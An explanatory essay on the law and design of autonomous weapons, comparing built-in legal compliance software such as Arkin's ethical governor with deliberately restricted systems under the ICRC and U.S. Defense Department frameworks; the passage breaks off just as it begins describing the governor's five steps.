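# Constraining autonomous weapons by design: built-in legal compliance software and deliberately restricted systems

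## What is an autonomous weapon, and how can its design constrain it?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A landmine, an old and simple example, explodes when something presses on it or comes near. Many warships carry rapid-firing guns, called close-in weapon systems, that can track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. Newer examples include some loitering munitions, small armed aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target, then dive into it. Governments and humanitarian organisations have argued for more than a decade about whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war. Much of the argument concerns what design features engineers and commanders could include or leave out so that a weapon attacks only what the law allows.

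So far, militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, found that users generally aim them at missiles, military radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can step in; mines are the major exception.

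That pattern may be changing. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a person chose the field, and AI identified and selected the targets in it. He said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

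### One attack, step by step

The crew of a loitering munition built to destroy air-defence radars stores in it a description of the radar signal it should respond to, sets an area for it to patrol and launches it. The munition is active once it needs no further input from the crew. Its receiver measures the electromagnetic signals around it, and its software compares them with the stored description. When a signal matches, the munition dives on the source and explodes. Other autonomous weapons follow the same sequence with different sensors, which may measure heat, light, shape, speed, weight or sound.

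The stored description, called the target profile, is the sensor pattern that represents a class of things and triggers an attack when matched. It can be as crude as a weight on a pressure plate, or it can combine the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of submarine. Engineers can write the profile as explicit thresholds or train a machine-learning system on examples. If they use a trained system, it may be impossible to state exactly what will match.

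A profile only approximates an object's legal status, and some profiles do this much better than others. A profile for an enemy submarine is unlikely to fit a merchant ship, as the ICRC points out, but a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well fit trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

The people who launch the weapon therefore know what kind of target it should strike and roughly where. They do not choose the individual target, and they probably do not know when the weapon will strike or who will be nearby. The profile must describe something lawful to attack, the sensor must detect it accurately, the software or fuse must respond only to a real match, and the munition must hit what it was aimed at. A failure at any of these steps can cause a false engagement, which is an attack on something that is not a lawful or intended target.

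The word "selects" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the machine deliberates. The ICRC holds that a human always makes the decision to attack when activating the weapon, and that the attack legally begins at that moment, even if the strike comes hours later. States and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. This matters because the law requires certain judgements before an attack, and after activation there may be no human involved to make them.

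### The Red Cross and American definitions

The position paper of October 2025 defines an autonomous weapon as one in which, after a human activates it, information from sensors triggers the use of force on the basis of a generalised target profile. The American definition is less specific about the mechanism. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's standing policy on the subject, covers any weapon system that, after someone has activated it, can select targets and use force against them "without further intervention by an operator".

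The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" but defines an operator as "a person", so the change seems to make no practical difference.

Neither definition depends on how sophisticated the technology is. The ICRC's includes weapons with no AI, and the American categories are based on the operator's role in choosing targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. Under both definitions, a weapon that will fire without a command, such as a ship's gun, is autonomous even if an operator can override it. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "operator-supervised".

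The American text is most useful for its account of what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a type of target does not count, even if the type is as narrow as one model of tank. A commander who sends a weapon after any tank of that model within ten kilometres has therefore left the selection to the weapon. A type of target is close to what the Red Cross means by a generalised profile.

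The clearest difference is over mines. The ICRC calls mines that a victim sets off "rudimentary autonomous weapons" and draws lessons from the treaties that restrict them, while the American directive does not apply to mines. Any assessment of autonomous weapons' record will therefore differ greatly depending on whether it includes mines.

The American wording may change. President Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026 that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that there is still no agreement on what the term means.

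### What the term leaves out

Both definitions exclude remotely piloted drones, because a pilot watching a video feed picks the target and decides when to fire. They exclude such a drone even if it can take off, navigate and hold its position by itself.

Weapons that home on a target a person chose also fall outside the definition. If a pilot marks a tank and the drone keeps steering towards it after jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot still chose the target. The U.S. Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous. It puts some "fire and forget" missiles in the same category, including ones that lock on to a target only after launch. The condition is that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

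That condition blurs the boundary, because the same missile could count as semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a known formation in empty desert and as autonomous when they fire it into an area to find whatever is there. The Red Cross might also set the boundary elsewhere, since its list of autonomous weapons includes sensor-fused munitions, which fall over an area and fire at vehicles that their sensors detect.

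Software that only advises a commander is a third related category. It may sift surveillance images and propose targets ranked by priority, but a person still has to order each strike. The ICRC calls these tools decision support systems and treats them separately. The weapon itself does not pick the target, but these systems raise their own problems, such as commanders who approve whatever the software proposes.

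Journalists and officials often describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" (choosing each target), "on the loop" (supervising and able to stop the weapon) or "out of the loop". American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Before the policy was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase did not appear in it.

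### The legal rules that matter most

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has no rules specific to autonomous weapons. Its general rules apply to them as to any other weapon, and four of those rules come up repeatedly.

**Distinction** is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on an enemy tank but not on a family's car. Many objects are harder to classify, because an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, meaning they are military in themselves. A civilian lorry that the army has borrowed to carry troops is a military objective by use, and stops being one when the army gives it back.

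**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an enemy lorry is parked against the wall of a crowded clinic. The lorry may be a lawful target, but blowing it up there would almost certainly be unlawful. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee before the attack, and there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

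**Precautions** are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. For example, a commander who can wait ten minutes for a school bus to clear a bridge must wait. The duty continues after the order to attack. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attacker must do everything feasible to call off the attack.

Finally, nobody may attack a person who is **hors de combat**, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands is protected from that moment. The ICRC warns that these movements may look to a sensor much like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon. Even people disagree about some signals. France and Belgium interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a request to talk.

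All four rules depend on facts at the time and place of the strike, and the person who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge those facts in advance. In the ICRC's view, that person must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active.

### Two ways to constrain the weapon

There are broadly two ways to address the gap between activation and strike. Designers can give the weapon a way to check the facts just before it strikes, or commanders can keep the range of possible strikes so small that a judgement made at activation will still hold.

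The first route is compliance software, which is built into the weapon, checks a proposed attack against coded legal rules and orders, and can block it. The orders include rules of engagement, a military's own instructions on when its forces may use force, which are often stricter than the law. The best-known design is roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which permits an attack only after a series of legal tests. A simpler kind, veto-only software, does nothing except stop attacks on protected people, objects or places that it recognises.

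The designers and users of a restricted weapon instead deliberately limit its targets, area, operating time or conditions of use. The idea goes back at least to 1907, when a treaty on naval contact mines required the mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC wants new treaty law to require such restrictions, including a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military objectives by nature.

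Both designs may use software, but the software needs different information in each. A deliberately restricted weapon can stay inside a set area for twenty minutes using its position and a clock, while a weapon with legal compliance software has to recognise a surrender in order to apply the rule on surrender.

### One case under each design

Suppose a commander expects enemy armoured troop carriers to come down a road past a village. The commander has a loitering munition whose target profile is the shape and heat pattern of that model of carrier. Farmers also use the road, and some families have begun using it to leave the village.

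With compliance software, the commander might let the munition patrol the whole district for three hours. It registers a match at the edge of the village. Before it dives, the software tests whether the object could instead be a tractor or a bus, whether it carries a red cross (armies use armoured ambulances), how many people seem to be close by, and whether the likely harm to them exceeds a limit that the commander set. One of these tests fails, so the munition flies on, and half an hour later it destroys a carrier in an open field. No human had to foresee either situation. But the tests depend on what the software can recognise. If the camera cannot see people sheltering under the trees beside the carrier in the field, the software will not stop the attack to protect them.

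The same weapon could instead be restricted and have no legal checks. The commander picks a two-kilometre stretch of road well beyond the last house, waits until reconnaissance shows the carriers approaching and no other traffic, and activates the munition for fifteen minutes and a single strike. If it finds no target, it disarms itself. The commander can say beforehand almost everything that it might hit. The drawback is that carriers that halt in the village or arrive late will escape. And if a family's van turns on to the road in the tenth minute and fits the profile, the weapon has no check to stop it from striking the van.

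In a very similar case, the ICRC concludes that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The commander of the restricted weapon can respect that rule by choosing the time and place well, or by not launching. The commander who covers the whole district cannot keep civilian vehicles out of the area and has to rely on the software to tell them apart from carriers. How far the law allows a commander to rely on software in this way is disputed. The ICRC holds that technical features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

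Many proposals combine the two approaches. The same munition could be confined to the two-kilometre stretch and also carry veto-only software that stops it from striking a vehicle marked with a red cross. The U.S. Department of Defense already requires a modest mixture of the two. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

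## Can a weapon be lawful if no person approves each attack?

Some weapons can probably be lawful in some places even if no person approves each attack. No treaty on the conduct of war expressly requires a person to approve each strike, and even the ICRC, which wants strict new limits, accepts that commanders can use some autonomous weapons lawfully. The dispute is over which ones, and how much a commander has to know before switching one on.

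### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Lawyers ask two questions about any weapon. The first is whether it is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, so that using it is illegal even against enemy troops. The second is whether a particular use is unlawful. For example, a rifle is a lawful weapon, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime.

Some weapons are unlawful in themselves because a treaty bans them by name. Others fall under general bans on weapons that cause suffering with no military purpose, weapons that users cannot aim at a specific military objective, and weapons whose effects they cannot limit, such as a contagion that spreads from soldiers to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the U.S. Naval War College, reviewed these bans in *Out of the Loop* (2013) and concluded that autonomy alone breaches none of them. They point out that the ban on needless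 suffering concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, and a fragment causes the same wound whether a person or a machine chose the target.

Human Rights Watch argued in a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that even if this were true, it would not make the weapons unlawful in themselves. They compare autonomous weapons to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The Scuds were too inaccurate to hit any particular target in a city, so firing them at cities was plainly illegal, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert with no buses.

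This defence, the best-known legal defence of autonomous weapons, covers a weapon that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians only if the weapon is restricted. Schmitt and Thurnher would call such an anti-personnel weapon indiscriminate by nature if an army intended it for use in cities. A weapon intended for empty places has to be able to stay in them, through limited range or a programmed boundary. It arguably needs a time limit too, because few places stay empty.

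The ICRC asks the same two questions but applies a stricter test to the first. Schmitt and Thurnher would call a weapon unlawful in itself only if it could discriminate in none of the circumstances in which it was meant to be used. The ICRC wants it to be capable of lawful use in *all* the normal or expected circumstances. If a weapon discriminates well in the desert but badly in towns, and the army expects to use it in both, it seems to pass Schmitt and Thurnher's test but fail the ICRC's.

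The ICRC also holds that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, because using it amounts to firing blind. It thinks weapons with machine learning and some swarms are likely to have this problem. Being able to predict what a weapon does clearly matters under the treaty rule, which is about whether anyone can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. The need to explain it is more debatable, because a crew might know from thousands of trials what a weapon will fire at without anyone being able to say why.

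Even if a weapon is lawful in itself, each use of it must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the duty of precautions bars a commander from using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job equally well, with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. The ICRC takes a similar view, and adds that an autonomous weapon may fail this test because it strikes too fast for anyone to intervene. The same rule can favour an autonomous weapon that would harm fewer civilians, in which case a ban would leave the commander with the worse option.

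### The argument against a ban

That last point is central to *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay that two American law professors, Anderson and Waxman, wrote soon after the Human Rights Watch report. They don't claim that autonomous weapons will generally be lawful. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy," they write, and they expected someone to build and sell a weapon for city fighting that shoots at anyone firing a gun, whether or not bystanders are present. They did not think the United States would consider such a weapon legal.

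They object to a treaty that would prohibit the whole category. They argue that automation arrives one subsystem at a time. First the machine points out a threat and a soldier decides whether to shoot. Later the machine shoots unless the soldier vetoes it, and later still the soldier has almost no time to use the veto. They think states will never agree on the point in this sequence at which a weapon should be prohibited. They also expect that the states that most want such weapons would stay out of a treaty or cheat. They add that machines might one day identify targets better than frightened soldiers do, and that a ban covering even development would prevent anyone from finding out. They would prefer that governments review their own weapons carefully, be open about the standards they apply, and let shared expectations develop from that practice.

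The worry about definitions now looks overstated, because the American directive and the ICRC already define autonomous weapons in roughly the same way, and most treaties have some hard cases. A more serious problem is that a soldier with half a second to veto an attack supervises the weapon in name only. A treaty may still work if some states refuse to join. The United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then.

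The possible benefit to civilians is the strongest of these arguments, but in 2013 there was little evidence for it. Schmitt and Thurnher offer two disasters caused by people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two American helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and destroyed them. These cases are good evidence that a human in the loop does not prevent terrible mistakes, but much weaker evidence that a machine would make fewer. The *Vincennes* computers showed the altitude correctly, but they were not used to decide whether the aircraft was hostile.

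Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature because no such weapons had "left the drawing board". That argument no longer holds after the drone swarm near Bakhmut.

### Judgements that only people can make

The ICRC argues that the rules of war work only through human decisions, because states and armed groups are abstractions. Some apply explicitly to people, such as the duty to take precautions, which falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the ICRC's view, a machine can do technical tasks such as measuring a signal and comparing it with a stored pattern, but people must determine whether the attack is lawful. That includes judging whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack in that place.

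An object's legal status is often not a physical property that sensors can detect. A hotel can become a military objective when troops are staying in it, and a bridge can become one when enemy forces are about to cross it, even though the bridge looks the same. Whether it does depends on what the enemy intends and on what destroying it would achieve that day. The status of tanks, warships and military radars is much more stable, which is why the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects of that kind.

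Finally, commanders have to make these judgements in advance, and the ICRC thinks they can do so only if the operation has few possible outcomes. It therefore wants limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and wants the weapon used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off where feasible.

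Hardly anyone rejects the need for human judgement. Seventy states jointly endorsed it in 2022, and American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase broad enough to cover very different practices.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people still exercise judgement over autonomous weapons, but do so earlier. Someone decides in advance how much civilian harm the destruction of a tank could justify and how certain the software must be about a target, then expresses both as numbers. The software applies those numbers much as a soldier applies rules of engagement. (Whether anyone can sensibly code proportionality in this way is a separate problem.) The commander judges whether the settings suit the battlefield and is accountable for that decision.

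They concede that such judgements become less reliable over time. A commander might rely on a study of when people in a district go to market, but people's habits change. The longer the weapon goes without adjustment, the greater the risk of a result the commander did not anticipate, and the harder it is to call the launch reasonable. Jamming makes this worse because it can prevent any adjustment after launch.

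### Why some want new law

In 2012 Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, including their development. It argued that the machines could not read people's intentions, that fighters could fool them by hiding their weapons, and that they would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that fighters have fooled human soldiers for centuries, that pilots already fire missiles at aircraft too distant to see, and that emotion also drives massacres.

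The two sides also disagree about the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause still protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that governments should test new weapons against it. Schmitt and Thurnher think it applies only where the law has gaps, and that few gaps remain. The ICRC left the clause, and ethics generally, out of its 2025 analysis, so its conclusions do not depend on the clause.

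If existing law already rules these weapons out, as the 2012 position holds, it is not obvious why anyone needs a treaty. The ICRC answers this objection better than Human Rights Watch's critics allowed for. States interpret the existing rules differently, so one government may approve a weapon that another would reject, and specific rules would give them a shared interpretation. Treaties can also go further than general law. States have often banned or restricted weapons that general law did not absolutely prohibit, after weighing their military usefulness against the harm they do.

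The ICRC would like states to act before armies come to depend on the weapons, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. Schmitt and Thurnher had already addressed that example, noting that militaries lost very little by giving up blinding lasers because lasers that dazzle people temporarily can usually do the same job. Giving up autonomy would be a much greater loss.

By 2026 the goal had become broader than a ban. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as a legally binding instrument to "govern the use" of autonomous weapons, which could permit some of them. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned in November that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

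### What must the commander be sure of?

Few of these writers think a person must judge every strike just before it happens. The 2012 call for a ban came closest to this view, since the ban would have outlawed any weapon that chose and attacked targets with no human involved. Schmitt and Thurnher quote the legal scholar Jonathan Herbach, who thought keeping humans in the loop "could be the only way" to comply with the law.

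The ICRC does not go that far. It asks whether the commander, when activating the weapon, can be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether the decision to launch was reasonable. The two tests are closer than they sound, because the ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the weapon's effects, and no commander using any weapon can be more certain than that.

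Schmitt and Thurnher disagree with the ICRC about how much of a commander's confidence may come from software that will check the facts later. Suppose a commander expects some civilians in the area but knows that the weapon will hold its fire if it detects a child-sized figure near the target. Schmitt and Thurnher would let the commander count on that check if it is good enough for the setting. The ICRC would give it much less weight, because it thinks that technical features alone do not satisfy the duty of precautions and that numbers cannot capture many of the legal categories. Under the ICRC's view, the commander therefore has to limit the operation until few surprises are possible, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher would also let the commander rely on better software. Whether one favors restricted weapons or compliance software depends largely on which view one accepts.

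Schmitt and Thurnher are right that the law holds people to a standard of reasonableness rather than perfection, and it would be strange to hold machines to a higher one. But it is reasonable to rely on a check only if there are good grounds to think it works in the conditions of the attack. The two views lead to much the same result when the facts on the ground are stable, but when those facts change quickly, Schmitt and Thurnher's view makes the lawfulness of the launch depend almost entirely on how good the software is.

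### How long and how wide can one attack be?

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of these rules, defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, including a defensive one. It does not say how long an attack may last or how much ground it may cover. That hardly mattered when an attack meant a bombing run, but an autonomous weapon might patrol for hours and strike several times. A lawyer could count the whole patrol as one attack or each strike as a separate one.

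The answer affects proportionality. Suppose a weapon can strike six air-defence radars on one patrol, five in empty fields and the sixth beside a block of flats. If the whole patrol is a single attack, a commander could weigh the deaths in the flats against the value of destroying all six radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander has to weigh those deaths against the value of destroying the sixth radar alone.

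The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but it holds that all these attacks begin when the weapon is activated. This follows from the view that people must make the legal judgements, though it sounds artificial because an attack would begin before anyone or anything had chosen its target. There is a precedent in a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine rather than when someone steps on it.

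At least ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that military advantage must be assessed from an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this up to a point. If the six strikes are all part of one effort to break open an air-defence network, the value of the sixth can include its contribution to that effort. If the targets are unrelated, the advantage of each strike must be assessed separately. An attack as a whole must also be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander couldn't launch weapons across a whole front for a month and call it one attack.

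None of this sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres, because what matters is how much could change in that time and place. A day over an empty stretch of ocean may be easier to justify than ten minutes over a suburb. Still, a commander who activates a weapon for longer, or over a wider area, has more possible changes to foresee.

### Radars at sea

A commander might launch a loitering munition for thirty minutes over open sea, far from any shipping lane, to home in on the radar of one class of enemy warship. Military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, and few civilians would be nearby. Schmitt and Thurnher use the high seas as an example of where even a weapon that cannot tell targets apart could be used lawfully. Anderson and Waxman expected early autonomous weapons to be made for settings like this, with machines fighting machines and few civilians around.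 The ICRC's restrictions would also allow this use if the munition was predictable and disarmed itself after the thirty minutes.

The commander still has some checking to do. Merchant ships use radar to navigate, so the profile has to exclude their signals. A neutral navy may have bought the same model of radar. The crew of an enemy ship might also surrender with the radar still running, and a munition that measures only radio signals would not detect the surrender. These possibilities are remote over half an hour with good surveillance of the area, but not over three days, because ships move and the commander's information from launch soon goes out of date.

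Requiring a person to approve the strike seems to add nothing here except a guard against those remote possibilities. This is the easiest case for autonomous weapons, and the 2012 argument about telling soldiers from civilians barely applies to it.

### Vehicles in an evacuated zone

Suppose the inhabitants have left a farming district, and a commander wants to use autonomous weapons against enemy vehicles there. If the target profile fits only tanks and one type of armoured carrier, both sides could again accept the attack, but the commander needs better evidence because an evacuated zone is rarely empty. Some people refuse to leave, others come back to feed their animals, and ambulances come in to collect the wounded. Civilians do not lose their protection by staying.

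The ICRC says that activating the weapon without knowing what else could trigger it in those conditions would be an indiscriminate attack. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly read the precautions rule as requiring the commander to use a surveillance drone first if doing so is feasible and could narrow down where the enemy forces are.

The positions differ if the profile also includes ordinary lorries, which the enemy has been using to carry ammunition. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning, the attack could be lawful because any lorry in a zone without civilians is probably military, even if the weapon cannot distinguish military lorries from civilian ones. The ICRC holds that a general profile of lorries cannot establish that any particular lorry is a lawful target, because lorries are military objectives only by use. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that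 an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action.

In practice the outcome should depend on how recent and complete the evidence of the evacuation is. A commander who has watched every road into the district since morning has a defensible case for a short attack on lorries, but one relying on last week's evacuation order does not.

### People in a city

The last case is a small armed drone that searches a city district for enemy fighters and attacks them. The problem is far worse here because people's legal protection depends on their actions and condition, which can change in seconds. A fighter becomes protected when he surrenders or is knocked unconscious. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and whether he is doing so may depend on his motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a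 military base. He is still protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is taking them to help the other side.

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. It also objects to their use in large numbers because of the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness could have that result without anyone ordering it, because the weapons would keep striking people who were already out of the fight.

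Even defenders of autonomy give little support to a weapon of this kind unless it can distinguish civilians from fighters much better than anything they knew of. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a weapon unable to make this distinction would be unlawful in itself, but they reject the conclusion that no machine could ever make it. They suggest that software could estimate the probability that someone is a fighter, lowering it if the person is the size of a child and raising it if the person is firing a weapon. They also note that a robot has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire until someone shot at it.

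Computer vision has improved greatly since 2013, so the part of the objection about spotting a rifle or a raised hand is weaker than it was. The part about judging intent has weakened less. Video cannot show why someone is carrying a crate out of a barracks. A human soldier may not know either, but can shout, wait, ask a neighbour or call someone who knows the district. A robot that fires only after someone else has fired would avoid some mistakes, but it would still have to recognise when the shooter had given up, or was a frightened householder shooting at an armed machine outside the door.

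There is precedent for treating weapons against people more strictly than weapons against objects. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC wants to draw the same line for autonomous weapons by completely banning those that target people directly. It argues that such a ban would fit current practice and would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed the weapons. Events in Bakhmut suggest that it is already late for that, but the legal argument for the ban does not depend on timing. Of the three cases, targeting people is the one where the lack of human judgement at the moment of the strike matters most.

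### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Schmitt and Thurnher think customary law requires every state to review a weapon before using it. The American directive of 2012 required two reviews of new types of autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before fielding. Weapons can fail these reviews. Anderson and Waxman report that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s.

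Under the U.S. Air Force's instructions, the lawyer reviewing a weapon makes the traditional checks: whether a specific treaty or customary rule prohibits or restricts the weapon, whether it would cause superfluous injury, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. The lawyer considers normal or expected use and does not try to foresee every misuse. The review usually leaves out proportionality and precautions, since those depend on the circumstances of each attack.

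This division of labour works well for a rifle, because the soldier who later decides whom to shoot is not part of the weapon. An autonomous weapon does some of what the soldier would have done, so the review has to cover that as well. The reviewer has to find out what the target profile matches and how the weapon behaves in bad weather or under jamming. If the weapon carries compliance software, the reviewer also has to examine the coded rules. Lawyers cannot do this without engineers and a great deal of testing. The results should also reach the commander in a usable form, because a weapon that passes review for use in open desert may be unlawful in a town.

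Software updates make legal review harder. The ICRC says that a state must carry out a new review whenever a change alters how a weapon functions or affects its results, and Schmitt and Thurnher say much the same about any significant modification. With hardware, it is usually clear when such a change has happened. But suppose reviewers approve a munition that recognises armoured carriers, and its makers then retrain the software on pictures taken in snow. The airframe, warhead and sensor are unchanged, but the munition may now respond to shapes it used to ignore, even in summer, and nobody can tell whether it does by reading the new software. Both rules would require a review if the change affects target selection, but finding out whether it does may take most of a review. An army that updates its drones every few weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures would face this problem constantly.

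A weapon that keeps learning after it enters service is an even bigger problem, because the version that attacks may be one that no reviewer has seen. The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons whose functioning could change during an attack. Its warnings about machine learning sometimes conflate this problem with another, which is that a trained system may be opaque and may fail on something unfamiliar. That can still happen when engineers freeze a system after training so that it stays as the reviewers tested it. Freezing the software and reviewing each new version would prevent unreviewed changes, but it would slow updates.

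Some of this review is easier for a restricted weapon. If a map boundary and a timer are mainly what keep it away from civilians, and the engineers change neither, a reviewer can concentrate on how an update has changed the target profile. Compliance software gives the reviewer more to re-examine, because a change to the part that recognises people or vehicles can alter the result of every legal check that relies on it.

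## How does software that checks each attack against the law work?

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor began in 2006, when Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed to the U.S. Army Research Office that he study how robots could obey the laws of war. The Army gave him $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Pentagon grants. He spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policymakers, the second designing a system and the third building a prototype. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use it.

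### Soldiers as the standard to beat

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to keep to the law in war, even with training. Soldiers are frightened, exhausted and angry, and some of them take revenge for dead friends or stop seeing the enemy as human. Even an imperfect robot would therefore reduce civilian deaths if it broke the law less often than soldiers do.

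His main evidence is a survey that an Army mental-health team carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. It drew anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Just under 10% reported that their unit changed the rules of engagement to get a mission done. On other questions the two services differed:

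| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

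Troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat non-combatants. Those who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations.

These figures support Arkin's claim that anger and misconduct go together, but they are much less useful as a standard for a weapon to beat. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains that the team counted stealing, needless damage to property, and hitting or kicking as mistreatment, and none of these is a decision to open fire. Many of the other questions were about attitudes. The Army's acting surgeon general told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment. Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans in which every man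 from heavy combat, a third of those from moderate combat and 8% of those from light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. This study is more relevant, but its figures don't separate the men who only witnessed atrocities from those who killed or helped to kill.

So nobody can work out from these surveys how often soldiers unlawfully shoot civilians, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. The surveys also leave out honest mistakes about who or what a target is, which are the mistakes a machine seems most likely to make.

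Arkin gives six reasons why a machine might do better:

- It has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It may one day carry better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- It has no fear or anger.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore whatever contradicts their expectations, which Arkin thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster.
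- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- It could watch the soldiers beside it and report crimes.

The point about self-protection seems the strongest, but it also applies to armed robots without autonomy, because a soldier who steers one from a distance is not in danger either. Arkin would answer that distance has not been enough to prevent abuses, which he notes have occurred with remotely operated Predator and Reaper drones.

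### The ethical governor, step by step

Arkin named his software after the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine to keep it running within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that releases a weapon. When the rest of the robot proposes an attack, the governor either allows it or makes the robot do nothing. The governor is one of four components in Arkin's larger design. As Park explains in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a summary of the roboticist's 2009 book, the other three would keep unlawful options from arising, update the robot's constraints after an attack, and help to assign responsibility to a person.

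Arkin and two colleagues built the prototype governor in 2009. It works in five steps.

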